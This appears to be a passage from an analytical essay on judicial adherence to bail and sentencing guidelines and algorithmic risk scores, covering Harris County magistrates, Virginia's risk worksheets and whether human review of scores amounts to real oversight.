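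These figures make the magistrates look more predictable than they were, because the researchers first dropped each magistrate's "unexplainable" cases, the ones every good tree got wrong. Those cases made up 2 to 33 percent of the decisions. Suppose a tree predicts 800 of 1,000 decisions correctly, and 150 of its 200 mistakes are in cases that every good tree gets wrong. Dropping those 150 cases raises its accuracy from 80 to 94 percent without improving the tree. With all cases included, the best trees predicted 60 to 99 percent of decisions correctly.

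The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases, so a formula that always predicted refusal would be right that often overall, though less often for the more lenient magistrates. The study shows that a few recorded facts predict many bail decisions, but its headline accuracy is a weak test of whether judges reason by formula.

The differences between magistrates are more useful for understanding adherence. In matched sets of similar cases, a magistrate's own decisions agreed about 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of defendants at random would agree more often, in 71 percent of cases, so the matched cases may have been unusually contested. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger.

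If Harris County introduced a risk score that treated youth as a major risk factor, a magistrate who was already strict with young defendants would appear to defer to the score and a lenient one would appear to resist it, even if neither had changed any decisions.

### Is a risk score the same kind of thing as a guideline?

Manchanda and colleagues see the argument over algorithms in court as a continuation of an older one about rules and standards. Rules are consistent and predictable, while standards let a judge respond to the individual case. Sentencing guidelines are meant to move judges toward rules, so on this view they are an early form of algorithmic control, and whether a computer is involved matters little. Virginia's system supports the comparison, since the state put the risk score on the same worksheets as the guidelines and gave both to the same judges.

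The opposing view is that risk scores changed the aim of sentencing. A grid ranks crimes and records by how much punishment they deserve, while a risk score ranks people by how likely they are to reoffend. The federal grid therefore leaves out most facts about a defendant's job and family, but Virginia's original risk score included employment and marital status. Sonja Starr has argued that such tools give discrimination a scientific justification. Virginia removed the socioeconomic factors in its 2013 revision, and Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that sentences changed as a result.

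A long criminal record raises the federal guideline range partly because it may make the new crime more blameworthy and partly because it predicts further crimes. Judges who follow the guidelines are therefore already using some prediction, as they would with an algorithmic risk score.

But the difference in aim helps explain the Virginia results. The same judges agreed with the guidelines in about 80 percent of cases and with the recommendation to divert in 44 percent. Those rates are not strictly comparable, because the guidelines offer wide ranges and a judge who departs from them must give a written reason. The pattern of overrides is better evidence, because judges were more lenient than the risk score toward the young and the unemployed. This suggests that they were declining to count facts that made a defendant riskier but not more blameworthy.

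The analogy between sentencing guidelines and algorithmic scores seems strongest for predictions about procedure, such as whether people will adjust a score's inputs when overriding it is burdensome. It is weaker for predictions about how often people will agree with a score, because that depends on whether the score is a measure of what they have to decide.

### Oversight in form only

Judges often reject recommendations, so they do not fit the simplest version of the common worry that people checking automated advice will approve whatever it recommends. Federal judges override the range on their own initiative in roughly a quarter of cases, Virginia's judges rejected most recommendations to divert, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. But someone can reject many recommendations and still miss the faulty ones. Nobody caught the error in Saul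 Molina-Martinez's range, for example. How judges respond to a mistaken score is a better test of oversight than how often they override. Maryland's judges did poorly on that test in drug and violent cases, where sentences moved in the direction of the worksheet errors.
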